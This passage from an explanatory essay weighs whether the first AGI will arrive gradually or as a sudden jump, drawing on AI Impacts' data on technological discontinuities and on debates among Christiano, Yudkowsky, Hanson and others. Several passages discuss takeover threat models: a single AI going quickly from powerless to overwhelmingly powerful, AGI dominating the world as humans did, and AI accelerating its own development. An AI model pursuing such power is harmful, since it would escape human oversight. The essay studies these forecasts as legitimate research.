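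This pattern supports Christiano's form of gradualism, which concerns quantities that many people are working hard to improve. The Atlantic records also support it, because progress was steadiest when shipping lines were competing for the Blue Riband. But the evidence covers only six measures of performance and three of value, and Grace says the value measures were especially hard to track, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

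A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the measures had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a forecaster who sees AI leap ahead should expect more fast progress afterwards, not a return to the old rate.

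### AlexNet and chess programs

Only two of the 38 measures concerned AI, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its past trend. One was the error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet, the neural network that Cotra suggested as AI's Kitty Hawk moment, won the contest in 2012.

The best entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest mislabelled 28.2 per cent of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*, and every entry in 2011 mislabelled at least a quarter. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend by a simple count of errors. Removing errors probably gets harder as fewer are left, so the paper also uses two scales that give more credit for removing the later ones. AlexNet was four years ahead on one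 and six on the other.

All three figures come from a trend with only two years of data, so they are weak evidence about how sudden AlexNet was. They do suggest that someone who looked only at the contest results would have underestimated AlexNet. Neural networks had jumped a few years ahead at labelling photographs, but over the following decade the same general approach took over most of AI.

The data for chess are much better, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs for decades by playing them against one another on standard hardware. The top rating rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump partly to faster computers, which the association introduced at about the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3. The list leaves out special-purpose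 machines such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Still, chess programs went from losing to the best humans to beating them easily without any large break in the trend.

### Nuclear weapons

Engineers compare explosives by their *relative effectiveness*, the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. In the thousand years or so before 1945, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale, which is one doubling every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was at about 4,500. That is another 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates about 7,000 years. Other reasonable ways of drawing the old trend still gave more than 3,000.

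The jump was so large because the bomb used a different source of energy. TNT releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while a fission bomb splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. The forces inside a nucleus are far stronger than the bonds between atoms, so a kilogram of uranium that splits completely releases more than ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Fat Man released much less energy per kilogram because most of its weight was other parts, and most of its plutonium didn't split.

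Fission bombs also need a *critical mass*. When a nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. Once each split causes more than one further split on average, the number of splits grows exponentially and the lump can explode. Engineers therefore couldn't start by building a bomb with a gram of plutonium and then make gradually bigger ones.

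AI Impacts attributes the jump more to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy than to the critical mass threshold, which many people cite. That seems right for energy per kilogram, because the threshold would have caused no jump if a critical mass had released only as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

The timing of the discovery also contributed to the jump. A few years before the first bombs, even most physicists didn't think them possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it deserved a significant share of national output, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that physicists discovered the possibility after nuclear weapons were already worth building. If they had known about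 it fifty years earlier, governments might have spent decades building small, poor versions first. AGI could make a similar jump if it depends on an idea that nobody has until the computers needed to exploit it already exist.

Nuclear weapons weren't clearly cheaper than conventional explosives of the same force. In 2014 dollars, building one more bomb like Fat Man cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same force cost about $5,600.

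The evidence for these prices is poor, as the researchers acknowledge. The price of the bomb comes from a story in which an admiral asked the pilot about to fly to Nagasaki whether he knew what it had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, not the casing and fuses of a finished bomb. Still, the prices suggest that a gradualist who tracked the cost of explosive force might have seen little change in 1945, even though one aircraft could now destroy a city.

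### How far to trust the rates

The researchers were looking for jumps, so 32 per cent is too high for an ordinary technology. AI Impacts describes it as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this bias. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the sample. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, which gives four technologies in 50, or roughly 10 per cent.

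An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied eight of the 50 and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Three in eight is close to Sempere's guess of a third. But the researcher pointed out that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are whole fields containing many technologies. A field has many chances to produce a jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower.

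Sempere's method also relied heavily on his own judgement. In the data behind the estimate, *Added techprior database* (2020), he recorded the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity. AI Impacts found no jump in 1903 for speed across the Atlantic, and in its airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 the only jump of more than ten years' progress came in 1956. Both can be right because Sempere was asking whether the Wrights were far more capable than earlier pioneers, while AI Impacts looked at how fast their successors flew. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the Flyer for the same reason.

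The size of a jump depends heavily on which curve the researcher extends. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* had about six times the volume of any other ship when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because the researchers had no long record for ships in general. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by cargo capacity and 407 years ahead by weight.

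But the warships had been growing faster than an exponential curve, and a hyperbola fits them better. The researchers used one of the form

**tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)**

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. As the year approaches 1869, the part in the inner brackets approaches zero and the predicted tonnage goes to infinity. On this curve, people should have expected ships of any size whatever by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead, however enormous it was. The corresponding figure for weight is about 13 years.

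Neither 400 years nor 11 describes what happened very well, since nobody built an infinitely large ship in 1869, and Sempere found in another study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, that no passenger ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899. It was therefore 41 years ahead of its successors. The same study shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend in round-the-world travel if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured by how many times the travel time halved.

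Even the 1919 flight may not qualify as a "large" jump. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), steamships took about 50 years to double their speed across the Atlantic. At that rate, they would have needed a century to become four times as fast. Since the last liner record in the data was from 1909, the flight would have been about 90 years ahead of the trend, just short of a "large" jump.

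Counting jumps in years also makes them hard to find in fields that move quickly. A ten-year jump is a gain of only 15 per cent for a measure that doubles every 50 years, but about a thousandfold for one that doubles every year. One commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret $1 trillion AI project at a time when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million. The computing used for AI was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold increase would put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted that even as a substantial jump, although the project's effects might have been extraordinary.

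### Jumps with little effect, and effects without a jump

Several of the ten jumps brought little practical benefit. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it. The buyers used it to lay telegraph cables, including the 1866 Atlantic cable. The Paris Gun could hit Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words and failed within weeks. While it worked, a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Alcock and Brown's nonstop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing, and most passengers kept crossing by sea for decades.

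Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Neither deaths nor cases jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend. An earlier drug was already effective enough to be nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin's main advantage was that it was much less awful to take. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin, and it kept growing at about the same rate afterwards.

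Another commenter on Sempere's post thought that asking whether progress was continuous was almost useless for judging the risks of AI, because a historian with enough hindsight and enough variables can make nearly anything look continuous. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the effects were sudden for people outside the field, as the arrival of large ships was for the Aztecs and for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over generations, but that gradual progress didn't prepare the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't looked for smooth curves, and that he had counted wartime radar as a discontinuity even though engineers had built several steadily better versions of it.

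The AI Impacts data therefore bear mainly on whether the first AGI will be a small step beyond earlier AI. The group came closest to answering how useful first versions are in Korzekwa's article, which he based on his impressions from the project, without a statistical test. He thought the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient.

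His explanation is that inventors who want to reach a milestone give up everything else, as when Alcock and Brown's bomber carried fuel in place of bombs. A more practical design takes longer, so somebody else gets there first. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser in 1960 partly because his competitors were attempting more useful designs. The poor first version then tends to improve quickly. The intensity of the brightest artificial light had doubled about every ten years since 1800, and after the laser it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years.

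Korzekwa thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four patterns in his article was mostly wrong. He named nuclear weapons as the clearest exception to the pattern that the first versions of a technology are usually poor. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little uranium or plutonium to spare, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. In peacetime they would probably have built a test device with no practical use first. If AI follows the usual pattern, Korzekwa expects important new abilities to appear first in systems that are generally poor. But he thinks a multi-billion-dollar government effort could produce a first version advanced enough to be a major global risk.

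## Why should the history of other technologies tell us anything about AI?

Nearly all the records AI Impacts collected are for technologies such as bridges, ships and guns. In September 2021 Bensinger asked why such records should matter to AI forecasts. He supposed there might be an algorithm, unlike current methods, that would let a computer reason about science as well as a human does without a huge amount of computing power. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, he pictured one universe that contains the algorithm and another that doesn't, and he couldn't see why bridge lengths or ship sizes should jump more often in one than in the other. If they wouldn't, the records aren't evidence about whether the algorithm exists.

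Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He imagined forecasters at the time of the first human-like apes measuring how high various animals fly, and using the spread to estimate how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere. Those records would not have helped them foresee a species that builds rockets.

This comparison is a little unfair, because everyone knows how it turned out. Forecasters using those records would have been right about almost every species and badly wrong about one. Christiano made a related point about technology in a later log with Ngo and colleagues. He argued that batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve unsurprisingly year after year, so Yudkowsky must have some way of expecting most years to be uneventful, and he asked what made AGI an exception.

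Bensinger offered two guesses about how the history of bridges might be relevant to AGI. The first is that people may be biased towards expecting leaps, in which case a long record of smooth progress is a reason to distrust any clever argument for a leap. The second is that the world may be hard to exploit. If nature's principles were easy to understand and use, inventors would make huge breakthroughs all the time, and a new intelligence could also do a great deal very quickly. If those principles are hard to use, even an AGI running on a secret algorithm would achieve less, just as a drug trial takes years however clever the drug's designer is.

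Ngo agreed with the idea of a stubborn world, though he thought Christiano believed it more firmly than he did. The idea is compatible with Bensinger's point about the two universes, because it concerns how much an AGI could accomplish, not whether the algorithm exists.

### A cause that nobody has identified

Shah thought a forecaster could learn from other fields without knowing what connects them. If discoveries rarely have an immediate impact in any field, he saw nothing wrong with supposing that some unknown reason explains this and applies to the next field too.

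People reason like this in ordinary life. Suppose a traveller in a foreign country finds the shops shut on Wednesday afternoon in each of the first thirty towns she visits. She doesn't know whether the cause is law, religion or habit, but she should still shop in the morning if she is in the thirty-first town on a Wednesday.

Shah's example was a sentence from a random sentence generator, "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home." All anyone knows about Alice is that she is a real person with a home in the United States. Shah would put the probability that the sentence is true below 10 per cent, and he would bet on it against anyone who knew no more than he did. His only justification is that most people don't have fake skeletons at home. He would be right to give a low number even if a critic complained that he had studied everybody except Alice.

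He would change that number as he learned more. It would go up modestly if he learned that Alice loves Halloween, a lot if he learned that she runs a haunted house every year, and to nearly 100 per cent if he visited and saw the skeleton. Shah thought he was at the beginning of this process with AI. He started from about 5 per cent and hadn't yet found evidence as strong as the haunted house.

He specified a random generator so that nobody could learn anything from the choice of sentence. If a neighbour had brought up Alice's skeleton unprompted, that alone would be evidence. People discuss whether AGI might transform the world because they think they have reasons to, not because it was picked at random. Shah and Bensinger disagreed mostly about whether those reasons are any good.

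Bensinger accepted that the argument was valid but thought it was weak in this case, because he saw AI as a different kind of technology from those that don't think. He would treat even ten thousand examples of smooth progress in those other technologies as a tiny piece of evidence compared with how much humans have done, or how clever GPT-3 is in the ways that matter.

### Many people and many ideas

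Shulman and Christiano both suggested that the common cause might lie in how people make progress, which would explain why bridges could be relevant to AI. Cotra defended the AI Impacts data on similar grounds. She thought the researchers had asked how often somebody finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology many people are already trying to improve. This assumes only that people work hard on both bridges and AI.

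Shulman's argument relied on the law of large numbers, by which many independent chance effects tend to average out. Suppose a year's progress in some industry is the sum of many unrelated improvements, and each improvement typically differs from its average size by as much as that average. With 100 improvements, the year's total will typically be within about 10 per cent of the expected total. With 10,000, it will typically be within about 1 per cent, so progress looks smooth even though nobody can predict any single improvement.

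The averaging fails if one idea can be worth as much as all the others together. Shulman thought the record of technology, including computer science, showed that ideas are rarely so unequal.

He also expected AI to start speeding up AI research, with progress becoming wildly fast towards the end, but he thought this could happen without a leap. Yudkowsky's scenario seemed to him to add a leap to an algorithm far better than anything before it, with no poor predecessors, in the same few years. He called this a "separate, additional miracle" and thought it made the scenario much less likely. If leaps of that size happen in, say, one five-year period out of fifty, then a scenario that needs one in the particular five years when AI research takes off is fifty times less likely than the same scenario without the leap.

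This calculation only works if the two events are unrelated. Nate Soares of MIRI described Yudkowsky as thinking that AI still lacks some large insights, and that things will go quickly once somebody finds them. On that view the leap causes the acceleration, so it isn't surprising that they happen together. Shulman's penalty therefore applies in full only if AI can speed up its own development without a new idea.

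Shulman had reasons to think it could. AI systems were already mastering a lot of mathematics and language in 2021, although he estimated that they used far less computing power than a human brain. They had also been overtaking people in one area after another for decades. These are good reasons, but they are the kind of facts about AI that Bensinger was asking for.

Shulman allowed that milestones are more likely than usual in stretches when progress is especially easy, as when researchers moved neural networks onto graphics chips around the time of AlexNet. He still thought that most milestones fall outside such stretches.

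Christiano gave two reasons of his own. Making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong fact about technology. Bigger rewards also draw more people to a problem, which he considered a slightly weaker fact about society. Either one could be enough to prevent a small team from surprising the world with AGI, because the team would need a problem that takes little work to solve and that nearly everyone else has ignored despite the enormous stakes. The Wright brothers had few rivals, but the first aeroplane offered little financial reward.

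Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work, and said that this alone didn't separate his view from Christiano's. Christiano also needed to claim something like the following:

- AGI will cost about $100 billion.
- Several organisations will each spend $10 billion before anyone spends $100 billion.
- The $10 billion will already buy much of the benefit, because there are no large thresholds on the way.

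Yudkowsky doubted these steps. He said that a job sometimes takes 20 people or 200, and that a group of core researchers often doesn't get better once it has more than about 50 people. He also said that sometimes no earlier version of a technology can do much of the same work. The atomic bomb supports this point about thresholds, since a tenth of a critical mass would not have produced a tenth of the explosion.

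Bensinger thought that large numbers of well-funded competitors could all miss the same thing, because even in a perfectly efficient market, investors can't price in a fact that nobody has discovered. He said that if physics had allowed one person to build a nuclear bomb quietly, that is how it would have happened, much as the mathematician Andrew Wiles worked secretly on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years. Karnofsky worried that anyone who reasoned this way would also have to believe the claims of a great many startups.

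Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea in AI helped more than using four times as much computing power, and he expected the size of jump that surprised him to shrink as the field grew. The transformer, the neural network design behind GPT-3, had been an exception only four years earlier. By his reading of the original paper, it was worth roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power for translating English into German and a tenfold increase for English into French. He said he didn't expect more gains that large, but Yudkowsky did.

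The exception matters because it happened in the same line of AI research that produced the systems Christiano was extrapolating from. He answered that the field had since grown. That may be right, but anyone applying his rule would have needed to know when the field had become large enough for it to hold.

### What history can teach about people

Ngo sympathised with Bensinger's view that claims about how AI thinks should count for more than historical examples. He still thought Bensinger undervalued the examples, and he listed three things a forecaster could learn from them.

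One possible reason was that different fields resemble each other. Ngo found Bensinger's case against this fairly compelling, although he thought there might be deep similarities that nobody understands yet, just as the laws of statistics apply to many unrelated subjects. History could also show how inventors make progress. If great leaps of insight are rare and AGI can be built without one, people will probably build it that way. Lastly, history could show how forecasters go wrong. If people usually exaggerate the difference between old technologies and new ones, they may be doing so with AGI.

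Bensinger answered with the example of nuclear weapons. Suppose one route to the bomb needs little insight and another needs a lot. Knowing that people will take the easier one doesn't help predict how big the explosion will be. He also doubted that correcting for bias would help much. He wasn't even certain that the average person overestimates prototypes, and he thought a forecaster would do better with some rough physics than with an endless argument about which biases skew estimates in which direction.

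This is a good reply about the absolute power of the first AGI, but a weaker one about how far that AGI will be ahead of the AI just before it, because the size of that step depends on how researchers get there. If they reach AGI through a thousand small improvements to existing systems, then the system they had after 990 improvements was probably nearly as capable. Ngo's point about insight is therefore evidence that the step will be small, even if it can't show how powerful the first AGI will be.

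### A warning in 1800

In Bensinger's main thought experiment, an alien visits in 1800 and says that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs that can destroy at least a city. What should the listener expect these bombs to be like?

Bensinger first asked who would build the bombs. He thought the idea of a lone scientist building one in a basement sounds absurd mostly because a city-destroying bomb sounds absurd, and the alien has already vouched for the bomb. Once the listener accepts that, the basement makes the story only moderately less likely. Similarly, he thought the idea of a few people building AGI sounds wild mostly because it is wild that anything could have as much impact as general intelligence.

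Bensinger then asked whether such a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. Someone who relied on the history of boats and buildings would call this extremely unlikely. He thought that confidence was unjustified, because the bomb works by a different mechanism from gunpowder and its power is a question for physics. Someone in 1800 might have had a valid reason to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not to claim it confidently.

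Even here, Shah was prepared to start from the historical record, giving about a 5 per cent chance that the bomb would destroy the world. He would raise that figure if he heard that the bomb used entirely new physics. He agreed that the record would then be harder to use, but he wouldn't discard it completely, because an unknown common cause might apply to new physics as well.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Hans Bethe and others used physics, rather than the history of earlier explosives, to calculate that the reaction would lose heat too fast to spread. But they could do this only because physicists by then knew a good deal about nuclei, and their calculations still left plenty of uncertainty about ordinary yields. Before the first test in 1945, scientists at the site bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses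 ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was a little over 20,000.

A listener in 1800 would have had no such theory and very little to calculate with. Bensinger's example is a convincing argument against confidently estimating 5 per cent, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

### What would change Shah's mind

Shah thought most of the disagreement was about whether AGI involves something like "totally new physics". If it does, he would move well away from 5 per cent.

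Bensinger didn't accept this way of putting it. He said he was starting from humans, whom everybody has seen, rather than predicting a mysterious new force. He thought a fairer version of the alien's message would be that the bomb uses processes like those in the Sun.

Shah replied that this depends on what people in 1800 knew about the Sun. If they thought it was a very large fire, the message would give them little reason to expect anything new, but if they knew it couldn't be a fire, they should raise their estimate. People learned that the Sun couldn't be a fire long before anyone understood nuclear reactions. In the 1840s the German physician Julius Robert Mayer calculated that a Sun made of burning coal would last only about 5,000 years. A forecaster can sometimes learn that a thing belongs to a new category without knowing how it works.

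The corresponding question for AI is whether the brain differs in kind from an artificial neural network. Shah saw no reason to think it does, so he kept his estimate of 5 per cent. He suspected that phrases such as "processes like those in the human brain" lead people to give a higher estimate by making the process sound unfamiliar.

Bensinger's bookshop analogy runs into the same disagreement, because it assumes that the customer knows from the sign what kind of shop it is. Bensinger described building AGI as something like "inventing a new human", while Shah thought it was more like making an existing machine bigger. The analogy shows what follows if Bensinger is right about what building AGI involves, but Shah doubted that he was.

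Bensinger's best evidence was that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. People can dismiss a coffee company that plans to take over the world because no drink has ever done so. He accepted that history mostly looks like a well-designed game, in which players gain small advantages and nobody finds a cheat that makes them invincible, but some of what humans have done seems to resemble cheating.

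He also acknowledged that humans faced no competitors that had science and civilisation, whereas AGI will. He thought this made a takeover less likely but not absurd, because the first AGIs might be much cleverer than people or much cheaper to run. Christiano disputed the precedent because he thinks humans differ from other animals mostly in degree.

Shah and Bensinger ended up agreeing on more than their opening positions suggest. Bensinger said that his 1800 example might not apply if people could observe that current AI systems are basically scaled-down humans. Shah agreed with Bensinger's last reply and guessed that AGI needs nothing like new physics. He was more confident of this for an AGI that arrives soon, presumably because its builders would have less time to find new methods. He still thought history was useful, because many new technologies also involve no new physics.

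### The same argument in 2008

Yudkowsky had argued about this thirteen years earlier with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They debated on a blog, and the posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

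Hanson began with the precedent of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that a team could build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and keep going. By 1968 his group was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Its members understood what computers could do earlier than almost anyone, yet the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that a few key insights are rarely enough, because good tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Christiano later said much the same about AI.

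Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to an AI that improves itself. He divided forecasting problems into three kinds. Engineers can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understand every part of it. Students can predict when they will finish an essay from when they finished earlier ones, because the same causes of delay recur. He thought neither method works well when the causes change, and that the best anyone can do then is picture the new causes and draw loose conclusions, only where the evidence is very one-sided.

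His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. He accepted extending that trend from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers produce the trend, and they have always thought at about the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect chips to improve faster than the decades-long trend, though he declined to say by how much.

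Hanson objected to the contrast between "surface" similarities and "deep" causes. He argued in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (Hanson, 2008) that a description can leave out most of the causes and still be the right one for a particular purpose. For example, someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the weight of its head but can ignore its colour. Colour and texture matter when deciding whether the hammer would look good on a wall. Hanson took his descriptions from research on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases over decades. He thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts mostly of his own making.

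Yudkowsky answered in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that people choose such descriptions by thinking about causes. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would not fit in a toolbox. People notice this when they imagine packing it, and then add shape to the list. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had reasoned in a similar way, without saying so, when he grouped farming, industry and AI together.

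Both men had a point, and Yudkowsky's own record is a reason to take Hanson's seriously. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he ridiculed the hope that a computer built as a neural network would think because brains are networks too, saying one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and expect it to walk. A later reader commented that this had "aged poorly", since neural networks went on to produce the most capable AI systems. Yudkowsky's logic was sound, because things that share one property needn't share another. But the resemblance he dismissed was a useful clue about which approach to pursue, though it couldn't have been used to predict how long success would take.

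### Which past cases are like AGI?

Hanson's forecast is far more dramatic than the first aeroplanes would suggest, because he based it on the few occasions when growth became much faster. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives his figures for the start and doubling time of each period. The last column is calculated from them.

| What was growing | Start | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
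|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | About 270 times |
| Industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | About 57 times, using 15 years |

If the next change brings a similar speed-up, simple division gives an economic doubling time of three to fourteen weeks. Hanson's own estimate was between a week and a month. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

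AGI fits several other classes at least as well, and each gives a different answer.

| Class | Past cases | What happened in them | Forecast for the first AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | Very many | Usually a poor first version, then years of investment | Little immediate effect |
| Changes in the growth rate | Three or four | Growth became tens or hundreds of times faster | An economy that soon doubles in weeks |
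| New intelligent species | One, if only modern humans count | Humans came to dominate the planet | Enormous effects, at an unknown speed |
| Next software version | Very many | Usually a bit better than the last version | Few people notice the difference |

A company could release the first AGI as the next version of an existing product, and it would still be an invention and a new kind of intelligence. Philosophers and statisticians call this the *reference class problem*. A case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and counting the cases more carefully doesn't show which class to use.

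One participant on LessWrong put the prediction of a machine intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that such beliefs had never come true. Yudkowsky preferred to compare self-improving AI with the origin of life. He called arguments of this sort "reference class tennis", and pointed out that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI was obviously like the class that led to the right prediction.

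Hanson thought Yudkowsky was wrong to accuse him of using a base rate to end the discussion. He said he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and he objected that they used concepts without much of a track record. He thought that the two kinds of forecast lie on a continuum and that people should compare how reliable each set of concepts has been.

A reader of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* suggested checking whether a class is suitable by testing for *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the results, a forecaster would have the same expectations for any case in the class as for any other. A student's homework assignments come close. If she handed in the last three a day or two before the deadline, she will probably do so again, even if she plans to finish this one eight days early. It is much harder to claim that a forecaster who knew nothing about the outcomes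 would expect the same from AGI as from a steam pump. The reader also saw little justification for either kind of forecast when events are rare and complicated.

Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists adjusted their reference classes after the fact. He had heard that Steve Jobs, with practically unlimited money to spend, couldn't find a successor 90 per cent as good as himself. He said a gradualist would have predicted that somebody among billions of people must come close, just as gradualists predict that the leading AI project will have close rivals. Ngo asked for a source and noted that Apple's share price looked healthy. Christiano thought that other technologies and past AI results were much more similar to future AI than Apple's search for a chief executive was.

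Shulman answered by looking for more relevant data. Statistics on human ability show that very few people are near the top in several abilities at once, so we should expect someone like Jobs to be hard to replace. Data on companies and innovations suggest that leading technologies are typically a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. This forecast is more specific than "progress is gradual" and allows for a clear leader.

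Thinking about causes can rule out some reference classes, but people may still disagree about the rest. In *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a fictional Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and never relights. The opponent adds that two people discussing what happens inside a living body can at least test their claims. Plato, who has the last word, replies that they may only be agreeing on something foolish.

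Yudkowsky and Christiano didn't agree on a reference class for AGI. When Yudkowsky grouped it with humans and natural selection, Christiano asked why the group didn't also include modern AI, *Homo erectus*, and even chimpanzees. *Homo erectus* made stone tools, spread across Africa and Asia, and lived for well over a million years without building a city. If it counts as the first version of human intelligence, then the class of new intelligent species also includes a weak prototype.

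## What does reasoning about intelligence itself predict for the first AGI systems?

*Homo erectus* had a brain roughly two-thirds the size of a modern human's. A forecaster who reasons about mechanisms wants to know whether the missing third contained some essential part or was just more of the same, because the answer suggests how AI might get from almost general to general. This question is one step in a longer argument for expecting the first AGI to have large effects early on, which goes roughly as follows:

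1. Human brains can do sciences, such as particle physics, that played no part in their evolution.
2. A computer can run a mind with this ability.
3. People can copy software and run it on more or faster hardware, which they can't do with a scientist.
4. AI research is itself a science, so a system that can do science can help design its successors.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, and everyone in the 2021 exchange took the second seriously. The other two steps depend on quantities that researchers can try to estimate, such as the cost of running a copy and how much a better AI speeds up AI research.

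The argument doesn't require a sudden jump. Someone can accept all four steps and still expect weaker AI systems to do a little science, run in a few copies, and speed up AI research slightly. Even Yudkowsky was confident only about what happens once AI is well above human level. He told Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, that the approach to that point could take months or perhaps a couple of years. He also acknowledged that half-capable AGIs might affect the world for an extended period first.

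### How many copies?

Suppose a company trains an AGI on computers that together perform 10^20 operations per second. When training ends, the company can run the finished system on the same computers. If one copy needs 10^15 operations per second to work at a human pace, the company can run 100,000 copies at once.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation would match the human brain. He thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. Over that range, the company could run between a thousand and ten million copies. A first version is also likely to be less efficient than the brain. If one copy needed all 10^20 operations per second, the company would have only one scientist, which would be very expensive to run.

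The number of copies isn't enough to predict their effect on the world. A hundred thousand copies of one chemist would share that chemist's blind spots, and they would need laboratories. Yudkowsky himself thought regulation would limit much of what cleverness could achieve. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly matter while approval took so much longer. He expected the world economy to stay close to its trend until an AI was capable enough to get around such obstacles entirely. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things, and he listed factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment as areas where better AI could have an effect sooner.

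### From apes to people

Tallinn summarised the disagreement about evolution in September 2021. One camp thinks that evolution was gradually improving hominid brains when it hit on a core of general reasoning, which took our ancestors from sorting bananas to building spaceships. This camp expects a similar but much sharper change in AI. The other camp thinks that brains improved continuously until they were good enough for culture to accumulate, and that this accumulated culture made it possible to build spaceships.

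Yudkowsky bases his argument for the first view on evolution. Natural selection changes a species by adding a few genes at a time, and each change has to be useful in the life the animal already leads. Because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, he inferred that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a huge number of new subjects together. He thought chimpanzees had at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the planet. He concluded that an AI with most of the right parts might likewise have very little of the effect.

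Christiano answered that natural selection didn't select for doing science or transforming the environment, so it could pass over useful intermediate designs, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and will sell the intermediate designs. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, comparing it to evolution stumbling on a jet engine when human engineers would have built propeller planes first. GPT-3 looked to him like a paper aeroplane that biology could never have produced. But he saw no reason why the propeller planes should have years to change the economy before somebody built a jet. Tallinn was less persuaded, objecting that driving towards a cliff on purpose doesn't soften the fall.

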